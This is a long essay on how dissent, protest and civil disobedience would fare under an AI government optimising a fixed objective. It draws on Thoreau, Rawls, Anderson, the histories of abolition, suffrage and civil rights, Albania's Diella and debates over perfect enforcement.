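# Dissent, protest and civil disobedience under an AI government with a fixed objective

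## What civil disobedience is, and what it means for an AI to govern by one objective

Civil disobedience is deliberate, conscientious and usually public lawbreaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners all practised it, and the constables, clerks, judges and jurors who dealt with them were human. An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or carries out government decisions at scale with little human discretion. It would deal with lawbreakers differently, and its response would depend largely on the goal its builders gave it.

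Most accounts credit Henry David Thoreau with the term "civil disobedience". For years he refused to pay his poll tax, in protest against slavery, the extermination of Native Americans and the war against Mexico. In 1846 Sam Staples, a constable in Concord, Massachusetts, asked him for the back taxes and took him to jail when he refused again. In an 1848 public lecture, Thoreau defended his refusal as a way to withdraw cooperation from the government and urged his neighbours to do the same. The lecture became an essay, which a publisher reissued after his death as "Civil Disobedience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* opens with this story.

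An automated tax office would probably have taken Thoreau's money. With access to his wages or bank account, it would have deducted the tax on the day it fell due, leaving him no chance to refuse. Without that access, it would have flagged the missed payment in the first year and issued a penalty. Its record would not have mentioned the war with Mexico or distinguished him from a neighbour who forgot to pay or was broke. Thoreau might still have broken some other law or given his lecture. But the years he went without paying before his arrest, and the constable's request that he pay before being arrested, depended on having people enforce the tax.

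### What counts as civil disobedience

The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience, from the American political philosopher John Rawls, is narrow. The act must be a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, intended to change laws or government policies. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole, and they appeal to principles of justice that the majority already shares.

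Philosophers agree on some features of civil disobedience and disagree about others. They agree that the person must break the law on purpose, out of sincere conviction. The conviction does not have to be correct, or even entirely reasonable. It does not have to be selfless either. Rosa Parks and Gandhi, for example, belonged to the groups whose rights they fought for. Nearly all philosophers also agree that civil disobedience is a form of communication aimed at the public or the government.

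Philosophers disagree about how public civil disobedience must be. Rawls held that it must be done in the open, with advance warning to the authorities. Critics reply that if anti-nuclear activists announce a trespass, the authorities will guard the gate. Kimberley Brownlee asks only that people claim responsibility afterwards. On her view, Edward Snowden's leaks about American mass surveillance qualify, because he publicly defended taking the documents even though he had taken them covertly. The dispute matters more under an AI administrator, because one that can predict a trespass has advance warning whether or not the activists give it.

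Rawls held that violent acts likely to injure people obscure the message. Brownlee drops nonviolence from the definition, and points out that setting oneself on fire can be an eloquent statement. Robin Celikates goes further and distrusts the category of violence itself, because calling a protest violent is a political move that tends to serve dominant groups. His account allows massive disruption, destruction of property and restrained force in self-defence, and excludes only paramilitary confrontation.

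Accepting punishment can mean submitting to arrest, pleading guilty, offering no defence, or not complaining about the sentence. Candice Delmas argues that only submitting to arrest follows from the idea of not evading the law. Other writers reject even this requirement, arguing that punishing justified disobedience is itself wrong.

Brownlee and Celikates widen the word "civil", but Delmas keeps it fairly narrow and adds a second category, uncivil disobedience, for principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. Delmas then asks case by case whether it was justified. This seems fairer to someone like Emmeline Pankhurst, the British suffragist, who in 1913 described herself as a soldier in a civil war and defended window-smashing and arson. Pankhurst meant to be defiant, and calling her civil obscures that. A broad definition is still more useful for asking how a government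 treats dissent, because a government that spared only protesters who met Rawls's definition would still have to decide what to do about the others. The broad definition requires neither nonviolence nor the acceptance of punishment, and it treats publicity as usual but not essential.

Several related practices do not count as civil disobedience on any of these accounts. Legal protest shares most of the features but breaks no law, although the police can change that by declaring an assembly unlawful. Conscientious refusal seeks an exemption more than a reform. Jehovah's Witnesses who will not salute a flag, for example, do not ask the state to abolish the salute. Thoreau's refusal to pay tax is a borderline case. Revolutionaries oppose the regime itself, or some core part of it, and may not care about persuading anybody. The counterpart within government is what philosophers call rule departure,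 in which an official refuses on grounds of conscience to do what the office requires. The standard example is a juror who will not convict under an unjust law. Where an AI administrator does the official's job, nobody can depart from the rule in this way.

The distinction between direct and indirect disobedience matters a good deal for machines. Parks's disobedience was direct because she broke the ordinance she opposed, which gave white passengers her seat. Anti-war protesters who sit down in a government building disobey indirectly. They break a trespass law they don't object to because they have no way of disobeying a war, and most scholars accept indirect disobedience for this reason. But courts in democracies convict protesters of offences such as trespass or disturbing the peace, not of "civil disobedience", so the official record of an indirect protest doesn't show what the protesters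 opposed. An AI administrator that searched its enforcement data for signs of discontent could wrongly conclude that many people object to the rules on trespass.

### A city with one score

Imagine a small city, Lowmere, whose council hands its budget, clinics, permits and policing rules to an AI administrator. The council also writes down an encoded objective: a goal or score, fixed in advance, that the administrator tries to make as high as possible. Lowmere's is a weighted sum of three indices, each running from 0 to 100:

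S = 0.4 × income + 0.3 × health + 0.3 × safety

For every policy open to it, the administrator forecasts the three indices, computes S, and adopts the policy with the highest S. It may do this very well, and it can run trials, consult experts and read every petition. But it uses what it learns only to forecast the indices, and no procedure allows anyone to revise the weights.

Suppose the administrator closes a night clinic in the harbour district to save money. Residents occupy the building, which is trespass, and argue that the forecast underestimated how many people there work late shifts and cannot reach another clinic. If they are right, and reopening the clinic would raise health by 2 points and lower income by 1 point, S would change by 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2, so reopening it would serve the administrator's own objective. This is dissent about means, because the residents claim that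 the government pursues its goal badly. The administrator can account for their objection when it calculates S, because better facts produce a better forecast.

Now suppose the administrator imposes a night curfew on people who live in migrant hostels. The forecast is that safety will rise by 3 points and income will fall by 1, so S rises by 0.3 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5. Hostel residents and their friends openly walk out after dark and wait for the police. They accept the forecast but say that a city may not confine people who have done nothing wrong, whatever the effect on safety. This is dissent about ends, because the protesters think the government pursues the wrong goal. The formula has no term for equal standing, so they can win the argument without changing any of the three indices.

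The disturbance does affect the score. If each march lowers safety by half a point, the score falls by 0.15, which gives the administrator a reason to prevent the next march but not to lift the curfew. Marches large enough to lower safety by more than about 1.7 points would cancel the curfew's advantage, and the administrator would lift the curfew unless it could stop them with a smaller loss to the score. It would give in just as readily to a mob that wanted a stricter curfew and could do the same damage.

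Suppose the council added a fourth term for equal standing, with weight w, and the curfew lowered equal standing by 10 points. Lifting the curfew would then score higher whenever 10w is greater than 0.5, or w is above 0.05, so the dispute is over the value of w. By leaving the term out, the council set w to zero, and it could not learn from any amount of data on income, health and safety that zero was a mistake.

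The two sorts of dissent can look identical to onlookers. If reopening the clinic would add only 1 point of health for the same 1-point loss of income, S would fall by 0.1 and the clinic would stay shut. A resident who thinks health should weigh 0.4 and income 0.3 would calculate a rise of 0.1 from the same facts. This resident's placard would read "Reopen the clinic", as the first protesters' did. Real movements usually contain people of both kinds.

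An obvious fix is to add a term for public contentment to the objective, so that protest of every sort lowers the score. The administrator would then detect that people are unhappy, but not whether their objections are justified.

People may also object that a government lacks the authority to rule, a complaint that is not quite about means or ends. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that power exercised through algorithms can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. Lazar writes mostly about platforms such as search engines and social media, but the same standards apply to an AI government. Someone in Lowmere could approve of every weight in the formula and still deny that the council had any right to hand the city over to it, an objection the formula also has no term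 for.

### Detecting, tolerating and suppressing dissent

An administrator *detects* dissent when it records an act as a claim against a rule, not just as a breach of one. An administrator that logs every curfew violation only as a violation has not detected any dissent. It *tolerates* dissent when it could stop the act but either holds back or punishes it lightly enough that people can do it again. A government that is too weak to stop a march, or unaware of it, is not tolerating it. An administrator *suppresses* dissent when its actions reduce how much people protest or how many others hear about it, whatever the purpose of those actions.

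The definition includes its last part because a government can suppress dissent without detecting it. Lazar distinguishes the means of governing power, such as law or algorithms, from its modality, which is how someone uses those means, such as by coercing, nudging or pre-empting. Staples coerced Thoreau, whereas a tax office that deducted tax at source would pre-empt him, suppressing his protest without having any record of it.

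### How far governments have gone

No government in late 2026 runs the way Lowmere does. Albania has made the boldest announcement. It launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister that September. Prime Minister Edi Rama has said that Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Some foreign commentary describes a far larger change, in which an AI avatar selects all supplier contracts, together worth more than a billion dollars a year.

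In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) judged the announcement to be close to public relations and understood that the state's information technology agency, AKSHI, would buy a different system for the actual work. Amendments to the procurement law in 2024 do allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. They also allow it to automatically freeze and unfreeze a tender after someone files a complaint, which is a small but real case of a machine handling dissent about means. Brojka notes that the amendments do not establish which institution is responsible for the system's errors.

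In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that Rama then presented a new centralised purchasing model on 17 November. In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that Albania was ready to start building the new electronic system. AI would analyse risk and help draft the documents, and Diella would oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions. So Albania has a permissive law and a plan, but apparently no machine that awards contracts. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, which built Diella, of rigging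 tenders in favour of a criminal group. If the charge holds up, it is relevant to the question of who gets to write the objective.

Procurement looks like the safest place to start, since matching bids to requirements seems technical. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, partly agrees in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, but he gives a counterexample. An official who steers a contract to a relative is corrupt, while contracts that go to an emerging community as it joins the political system serve a different purpose. An algorithm built to stamp out favouritism may or may not be able to distinguish between the two. In Lowmere's terms, "best value" is also an encoded objective that people can dispute.

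Livermore uses *algocracy*, which other writers apply to rule by algorithm in general, only for algorithms that support public administration inside human institutions, where officials still argue, object and delay. In what he calls an *algoarchy*, that resistance is gone and orders pass from the top without obstruction. Lowmere is an algoarchy by construction. A country with humans in the loop could be either, because a government that relied on many isolated workers clicking "approve" would still be an algoarchy. Albania has promised that humans will make decisions, but which of the two it has depends on what those humans can refuse to do.

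On what would become of dissent in such a place, and whether anyone should mind, there are roughly four views:

- Moral progress has depended on minorities who broke rules, so a government that fixes its objective also fixes its moral mistakes.
- A law worth having is worth enforcing every time, and an administrator that made no exceptions would be fairer than officials who pick and choose.
- An anticipatory government, which predicts needs and complaints and acts before anyone voices them, would leave people with little to protest about.
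- An administrator designed to be uncertain about its own goal would have reason to leave room for protest, as evidence of what the goal should be.

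## The view that moral progress depends on minorities who break rules

The end of legal slavery is the standard example of moral progress, a change in a society's norms that is also an improvement. For most of the eighteenth century, British and American officials treated slavery as ordinary commerce. Those who objected were mainly a few religious dissenters and enslaved people, whose resistance was usually illegal. On the first of the four views, societies tend to discover that they are pursuing the wrong goal through dissent and lawbreaking by such minorities, so a society whose AI administrator prevented every breach of the law would be unlikely to discover its mistake.

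Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, makes the most developed argument for the historical part of this view. She writes about slavery and its abolition, so applying her argument to an AI government extends it beyond her subject.

### How power distorts moral beliefs

Anderson starts from the psychological claim that people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it hard to distinguish what is right from what they want. Often without noticing, they adjust the facts or the principle until what seems right matches what they want. Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* retells Anderson's example of the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who believed in universal human rights and saw that they condemned slavery. But he imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and concluded that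 their masters should first teach them how to handle freedom. Under this scheme, most people born into slavery would have stayed in it for decades. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because any delay would violate those rights.

Condorcet's principle was right but he had the facts wrong, which seems to be common. Anderson (2020), in *The Epistemology of Justice*, argues that opponents in disputes about justice often share moral principles but disagree about the facts, and that motivated reasoning and ideology distort people's beliefs about those facts. If so, some dissent about ends will look like dissent about means. An AI administrator that learned from records compiled by the powerful could make biased forecasts even before anyone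 argued about the weights in its objective.

Anderson claims that argument alone rarely corrects this kind of bias. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), she discusses how white American abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule by asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves. The slaveholders accepted the rule but denied that it required them to free anyone. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, wrote in 1823 that a father may want his son to obey him without being bound to obey his son. Appeals to equality before God failed for the same reason, since both sides believed in it but disagreed about what it required.

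This is decent evidence about slaveholders, who had the most to lose by being persuaded, and weaker evidence about everyone else. Philadelphia's Quakers, some of whom owned slaves, argued among themselves for decades and banned slaveholding among their members in 1776. Legislatures have also protected animals and young children, who organised no resistance, so resistance by the excluded cannot be the only way norms improve. A more defensible claim is that argument seldom persuades people who profit from a practice and can ignore those it harms.

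### Contention and experiments in living

Anderson's main remedy is contention, meaning the ways people complain about rules, demand different ones and interfere with the rules' normal operation. Disruption forces powerful people to respond to criticism they could otherwise ignore, and it also supplies evidence. For example, enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved, even though slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Enslaved people who stayed broke tools or walked off plantations without a pass, which Anderson reads as declarations that they did not accept the regime.

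Excluded people also corrected their allies. White abolitionists tended to describe slavery as cruelty and deprivation and to ask for sympathy and protection for its victims, while Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. Kinder masters could have reduced the cruelty, up to a point, without granting those rights, so the two groups disagreed about goals even though both wanted to end slavery.

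Anderson's other remedy is the experiment in living, an idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that because people are fallible, they need different ways of life to compare as well as different opinions, and that they find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. He expected only a few people to improve on custom, and wanted society to leave them room to try. He was arguing for legal liberty, up to the point of harm to others, and did not recommend breaking the law. But his argument gives a reason to worry about a government that can stop every departure from its rules, because some of those departures are experiments in living.

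Anderson applies the idea to whole societies, which can adopt new rules and see whether everyone can live with them. The people affected have to help judge the result, which the residents of Lowmere could not do.

In *Making Space for Justice*, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams goes further, describing social movements as "engaged moral inquiry" that can produce knowledge about justice that philosophers lack. She argues that close attention to injustices such as the 1955 murder of Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, in Mississippi taught people that justice requires compassion as well as respect. She also holds that collective disobedience can be a form of conscientious citizenship. If movements only corrected bias, a government might need only better facts and adjustable weights. If they also develop new moral ideas, the government would sometimes need to add a term to its objective that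 nobody had thought of when the council wrote the formula.

### The abolition of slavery

The official purpose of the slave trade was to serve British commerce. According to Tam, the British public saw the trade until the 1770s as a necessary evil that kept the nation prosperous. People counted the enslaved as property and labour in this calculation and ignored their interests.

The British campaign against the slave trade was almost entirely legal. From 1787 the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade printed pamphlets, held meetings and organised petitions. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and Thomas Clarkson, one of the society's founders, estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar. Anderson (2014) says in *Interview by Simon Cushing* that the British abolitionists essentially invented the social movement, including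 the slogans and the reports on how legislators had voted. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 but did not abolish slavery itself.

Tam thinks this episode fits Anderson's theory badly. The founders, petitioners and boycotters were mostly white Britons, so others spoke for the enslaved, who could not contend directly with the slave traders. Tam also argues that many Britons already knew the trade was wrong, and that the movement succeeded by making it a matter of national honour. This seems right about 1807, but the enslaved played a much more direct part in what followed.

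At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved workers in Jamaica stopped work. Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, had planned a strike for wages, but on 27 December people began to burn plantations, and the militia took about a week to defeat them. Even refusing to work was illegal. About 14 white people died, and the authorities executed more than 300 of the enslaved, including Sharpe. White mobs then blamed missionaries for the revolt and wrecked their chapels. Some of the missionaries went to Britain and told audiences what they had seen. In 1833 well over a million people signed petitions against slavery. That August, Parliament passed an act to free the enslaved people in the colonies on 1 August 1834. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* puts their number at more than 800,000. Legal and illegal protest worked together here, and it is hard to say what either would have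 achieved alone.

In the United States the official ends were the preservation of the Union and of property. The framers of the Constitution counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when they allotted seats in the House of Representatives, but the extra seats went to the states that enslaved them. Abolitionists legally petitioned Congress, but from 1836 to 1844 the House set their petitions aside without debate. The legal scholar David Richards argues that repression of antislavery speech deprived the South, and for a long time the whole nation, of reasonable public discussion of slavery.

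Enslaved people broke the law by escaping, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 exposed anyone who helped them to a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. The 1850 census recorded only 1,011 escapes among 3.2 million enslaved people. But *The underground railroad and the struggle against slavery* (Blackett, 2014) considers how fugitives and their helpers affected local, state and federal politics in the decade before the Civil War, and how much opposition the law provoked. Some of that opposition came from jurors. In 1851 a Philadelphia jury took about 15 minutes to acquit a miller charged with treason for refusing to help recapture fugitives.

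Defenders of the act said that the founders had made a covenant to return escaped slaves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, replied in a passage quoted by Liberty Fund that the founders could not bind anyone to do what they had no right to do themselves. People in Lowmere could make the same argument against a formula that an earlier council had fixed.

During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people left the plantations for the Union lines. The historian David Roediger said that "the slaves emancipated themselves in large measure" because their actions led to Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation (Diepenbrock, 2014, *Professor links slavery emancipation to other social movements*).

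### The terms of free labour

Abolition left open what freedom would consist of. In the British West Indies, officials wanted freed people to go on producing sugar and did not ask whether they wanted to. Parliament turned most of them into "apprentices" who owed their former owners up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week. It also compensated the planters, paying those in Jamaica about £6 million. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes how salaried magistrates oversaw the Jamaican scheme and took over the power to punish workers.

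The Emancipation Act banned slowdowns and most other bargaining tactics that freed people might have used. Apprentices in Essequibo, British Guiana, stopped work anyway in August 1834, and the colony hanged one of them, Damon. Parliament had meant the apprenticeship to last up to six years, but it ended after four.

Many freed people then worked shorter hours on the estates, grew their own food and spent more time with their families. Jamaican sugar output fell by about half. In 1842 a parliamentary committee attributed the decline to the planters' difficulty in getting steady labour and the high wages they had to pay. Many white observers, including abolitionists, took it as a sign that freed people were lazy or unfit for freedom. Anderson replies, in Tam's summary, that these observers admired the ideal of being one's own boss but failed to recognise it when Black people acted on it.

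In the American South, too, freed people bargained over more than wages. At the end of the first year of freedom, freedmen demanded that employers take women and children back onto the plantations, according to the online exhibition After Slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and concludes that freed people won more freedom by taking part in these disputes than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have won them. These disputes are probably the most useful of Anderson's cases for thinking about an AI administrator. Colonial officials had good figures on sugar but drew the wrong conclusion from them, because output did not measure what freed people wanted from freedom.

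### Votes for women

James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, wrote in 1820 that women needed no vote because their fathers or husbands shared their interests. On this theory, the official aim was to represent the nation's households, and women counted only through the men who headed them. The theory was harder to attack because it did not openly deny that women's interests mattered, and its defenders could say they had already taken women into account.

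For decades most suffragists kept to legal methods. In 1867 John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, moved to replace "man" with "person" in a bill that extended the vote. The House of Commons defeated the motion by 196 votes to 73 and, according to Anderson, practically laughed at Mill for suggesting it.

In the United States, Susan B. Anthony argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which made her a citizen, also gave her the right to vote. On 5 November 1872 she voted in Rochester, New York, along with more than a dozen other women. She could vote because election inspectors had agreed, after an argument, to register her. Federal officers arrested her two weeks later. At her trial in 1873 the judge ordered the jury to find her guilty and fined her $100, which she refused to pay. In 1875 the Supreme Court ruled in another woman's case that citizenship did not include the right to vote,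 which closed the legal route Anthony had hoped to open. An automated electoral roll would have rejected Anthony's registration, so she would not have voted illegally or stood trial.

In Britain the Women's Social and Political Union, which Emmeline Pankhurst founded in 1903, turned to more disruptive methods. Its members heckled ministers, then smashed windows, and later set fire to empty buildings. In 1911 some suffragists risked a £5 fine by refusing to fill in the census or hiding on census night, arguing that a state that did not treat women as citizens had no right to count them. About a thousand campaigners went to prison. From 1909 many of them went on hunger strike, and prison doctors embarrassed the government by force-feeding them.

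In April 1913 Parliament passed the "Cat and Mouse" Act, which let the authorities release hunger strikers whose health was failing and rearrest them once they had recovered. Police arrested Pankhurst 12 times within a year, and she served about 30 days of a three-year sentence. Parliament intended the act to prevent deaths in prison, and it gave the women nothing they had asked for. Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918 and to women on equal terms with men in 1928, while American women won a constitutional amendment in 1920. Historians still disagree about whether the British militants helped win the vote.

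### Civil rights and King's case for tension

When the Supreme Court upheld segregated railway carriages in 1896, it reasoned that a legislature could consider the people's customs and comfort, as well as public peace and good order. Those were the official aims of segregation, and only white people's comfort counted. Most Black Southerners could not vote for the legislatures that made this judgment.

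The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, began on 5 December 1955, four days after police arrested Rosa Parks. About 40,000 Black passengers stayed off the buses. The organisers at first asked for courteous drivers, some Black drivers, and a seating rule under which nobody had to give up a seat. The city could have granted all of this and kept segregation, but it refused, and the organisers' lawyers then challenged segregation itself in court. The requests and the lawsuit were legal, but it was less clear whether the boycott was. A grand jury indicted more than 80 people under a state law against boycotts, and a judge fined Martin Luther King Jr. $500. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses in November 1956, and the boycott ended the following month, after 381 days.

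On 1 February 1960 four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in a Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. About 70,000 people joined sit-ins across the South over the next year and a half, and police arrested roughly 3,600 of them, mostly for offences such as trespass. Woolworth's desegregated the Greensboro counter that July.

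In Birmingham, Alabama, in April 1963, King led a march in defiance of a court order and went to jail, where he wrote the "Letter from Birmingham Jail". Eight white clergymen had called the demonstrations untimely and urged negotiation. King agreed that negotiation was the aim, but wrote that Black leaders had already tried it, and that merchants had promised to take down humiliating signs from their stores and then broken the promise. Direct action was meant to create enough tension that a community which had refused to negotiate would have to. King believed the protests only brought into the open tension that already existed.

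King distinguished a negative peace, the absence of tension, from a positive peace, the presence of justice. An administrator that relied on a safety index would struggle to tell them apart. Birmingham would have scored well on the index in March 1963 and badly in May, when the police turned dogs and fire hoses on marching schoolchildren.

King also argued that a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority without being bound by it, or if the minority had no part in making it because its members could not vote. He added that a law can be just on its face but unjust in use, as when officials use a parade permit rule to keep Black people from protesting. On the day of the march, nobody could have said for certain which of the marchers' acts were crimes, and the Supreme Court took years to settle the question. In 1967 it upheld the convictions of King and others for defying the court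 order. In 1969 it threw out another leader's conviction for marching without a permit, because the city had applied its parade rule unconstitutionally.

Birmingham's merchants agreed on 10 May to desegregate their lunch counters and fitting rooms and to hire Black staff. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics episode, Anderson adds that the televised violence embarrassed Northern businesses, which pressed their Southern branches to change. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year.

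### Whether calling this progress begs the question

Someone could accept this history and still object that calling it progress is circular. People today approve of abolition because abolition shaped their beliefs. A society that had kept slavery might approve of its own history just as much.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, replies that we can judge the process of change without assuming that the outcome was good. If people changed their norms by learning something, we have reason to think the new norms are better. Two ways of learning are reducing bias and experiments in living. Anderson compares these methods to a double-blind drug trial, which does not guarantee a true result but is more trustworthy than a doctor's hunch. Before abolition, slaveholders were judging their own case. Afterwards, the people they had enslaved could testify and vote, at least for a while,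 and whole societies had tried free labour.

The test also rules out some changes. Southern states brought back white rule after 1877 by using violence and rigged voting laws to keep Black citizens from the polls. By Anderson's standard, that process deserves no trust, whatever one already thinks of segregation. Anderson accepts that movements can also be reactionary, and asks whether each one counteracts the biases of the powerful.

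Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, argue that this reply is still circular. Anderson's method gives equal weight to everyone affected, which assumes that all human beings have equal moral status. Few people accepted that assumption until fairly recently, and a slaveholder would have denied it. Blunden and Lane instead defend it by arguing that norms of equal status help large groups of strangers to cooperate, and work best when people hold them for their own sake. They offer this as a reason for confidence in the assumption and do not claim to have proved it.

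They are probably right that Anderson needs a moral premise, though it may be a smaller one than they suggest. Slaveholders' own courts accepted that nobody should judge their own case, which is enough to cast doubt on a slaveholder's verdict about slavery. But deciding how much weight to give the testimony of the enslaved does seem to require some claim about equal status. A procedure that let people revise an AI administrator's objective would need a similar premise, because it would have to specify whose objections count.

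## Whether every law should be enforced without exception

The second of the four views is that any law worth having should be enforced every time. Its supporters favour perfect enforcement, in which the authorities detect and punish every breach or make breaches impossible. No human police force has come close to this. An AI administrator with access to cameras, bank accounts and the controls of cars and doors could come much closer, at least for some laws. Someone who holds this view can admire Rosa Parks and still think that a modern democracy has better ways of correcting its laws than letting people break them.

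### The case for full enforcement

Officials who cannot enforce a law against everyone have to choose whom to enforce it against, and they have often chosen by race, wealth or personal connections. Birmingham's officials chose by race when they used the parade rule against Black marchers. Livermore, who distrusts rule by algorithm, concedes in The Regulatory Review that whether a defendant gets years in prison or supervised release can depend on the judge or prosecutor. Calo (2010), in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, notes that several legal scholars, including Neal Katyal and Elizabeth Joh, have favoured enforcement by design, such as a speed bump that slows every driver, because it discriminates less or works better. It discriminates less only if a city spreads its speed bumps and cameras evenly across neighbourhoods.

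*Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI systems should adopt, defends uniform enforcement as a good in itself. People can check whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally without first agreeing on whether each rule is just, and strangers need that predictability to deal with one another. It adds that most lawbreaking, such as fraud, theft and bribery, is self-interested and shifts losses onto other people. The paper is about what AI systems should refuse to help their users do, and it does not recommend perfect enforcement. But its point about ordinary crime is surely right, and anyone who defends looser enforcement has to address it.

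Full enforcement should also mean fewer victims. *Ideal enforcement*, an essay on traffic policing, lists the number of road deaths as its first problem. Calo worries about perfect enforcement but still asks whether a society that could make murder impossible would choose not to.

Strict enforcement might get bad laws repealed faster. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get them repealed than to enforce them strictly. While enforcement is lax, influential people can ignore a bad law, so they have no reason to repeal it. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, reviews a working paper by Oliver Browne and colleagues that gives Grant some support. In their field experiment, the city of Fresno, California, used smart meters to fine some households automatically for breaking its rules on water use. The share of households punished rose from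 0.1% to 14%, and violations fell by 17%. Complaints rose about twelvefold, and the city cancelled the automated fines.

Fresno's householders got relief quickly because they were numerous and could vote. Even so, the city stopped enforcing the rule but kept it. In Lowmere, full enforcement of the curfew would fall on hostel residents, and most other people in the city would never notice it. Grant's remedy seems to work when a bad law burdens people with influence, which enslaved people and Black Southerners under segregation lacked.

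### Raz on lawful channels

The usual reply is that a liberal state gives everyone some influence. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built an argument on this, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A right protects people even when they use it badly, as freedom of speech protects foolish speech. A right to civil disobedience would therefore protect people who break the law for causes we detest. Raz thought such a right could come only from the right to take part in politics. An illiberal state denies its subjects part of that right, and they may exercise the missing part as if the law recognised it. A liberal state, by definition, protects all of it, which leaves no basis for a right to disobey.

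Raz accepted that particular acts of disobedience could still be justified in a liberal state. His argument therefore doesn't show that such a state should punish every breach, but it removes one reason against doing so.

David Lefkowitz replies that democracies have to cut debates short to decide anything. A minority that lost might have won with more time or money, and disobedience lets it go on arguing after the vote. Bertrand Russell complained that the people who control the media give unpopular views little space unless their supporters do something sensational. His complaint is probably weaker now that anyone can publish online, though what they publish may go unseen. Kimberley Brownlee rejects Raz's starting point and bases the right to civil disobedience on sincere conviction.

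Raz's argument helps an AI administrator less than it first appears to. Nobody in Lowmere can revise the weights, so the law allows the hostel residents no political participation on the question that matters most to them. By Raz's test they would have a right to disobey, and the administrator could not rely on the argument until the city created a lawful way to change the objective.

### Two automated buses

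Suppose Montgomery had automated its bus segregation in 1955. In one version, cameras record where everyone sits and the city mails a fine to anyone in the wrong seat. Rosa Parks keeps her seat, rides home and receives a bill for $14, which is what her conviction actually cost her. She can refuse to pay, contest the fine before a judge or show the bill to a newspaper.

In the other version, the seats contain sensors and the bus will not move while a passenger sits in the wrong one. Parks sits down and the bus stays at the kerb. The city does not fine, charge or try her. The other passengers are late for work and tell her to stand up, so a dispute between a citizen and the city becomes a quarrel among passengers. Calo similarly observes that Parks would never get to the front of the bus. A rule that works this way leaves no offence for prosecutors to pursue or courts to review.

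Protesters could still resist the locked bus at first. Twenty people sitting in the wrong seats on twenty buses could halt the whole service. The city could then install seats that fold away or doors that open only for passengers with a permitted seat, and each redesign would leave protesters with fewer options.

Making a law impossible to break would not necessarily prevent people from challenging it in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia overstates the problem when it says that nobody can test a law's constitutionality without breaking it. Bus segregation in Montgomery ended because four Black women whom drivers or police had mistreated on the buses won a civil suit against the rule, not because of Rosa Parks's criminal appeal. Riders on a bus that made it impossible to break the rule could bring a similar suit if a court would hear them, but they would have no arrest like the one that set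 off the boycott.

### What Custers expects to be lost

The two buses correspond to the two routes to perfect enforcement that Custers (2023) describes in *The right to break the law?*. The first is surveillance, which detects each breach so that punishment can follow. In many countries speed cameras already work almost without human help. Limited human capacity has held this route back. Systems that read licence plates, for example, produce so many alerts that officers often turn them off, but AI can process the alerts. The second route is technoregulation, which means building the environment so that breaking a rule is impossible. The software in some drones, for example, prevents them from flying near an airport.

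Custers, a legal scholar at Leiden University, expects technoregulation, the use of technology to enforce rules, to make rules harder for people to challenge. Under apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States, the procedures for changing unfair rules were also unfair. Some disobedience is often needed before those who suffer under a rule can join the negotiations. Technoregulation makes challenging a rule harder still because people may not know who set it or whom to sue.

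Judges would also lose discretion, because fewer cases would reach them. Custers imagines a camera that fines a man for speeding when his wife is in labour beside him. A court can cancel the fine, but only if he brings the case. Judges also settle what a rule means. Under Montgomery's ordinance, a passenger who refused to move committed an offence only if another seat was vacant in their own section, and no such seat was vacant when the driver told Parks to stand. The prosecutors used a state law instead. A programmer automating the ordinance would have had to pick one reading, and riders might never have learned which.

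The third loss is proportionality. Dutch authorities recorded 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020, and Custers doubts that anyone could obey every rule all the time. When Iowa's senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, supporters of the ban said that drivers deserved a sporting chance of not being caught. That argument is weak for speeding, which kills people, but more persuasive for crossing an empty street against the light.

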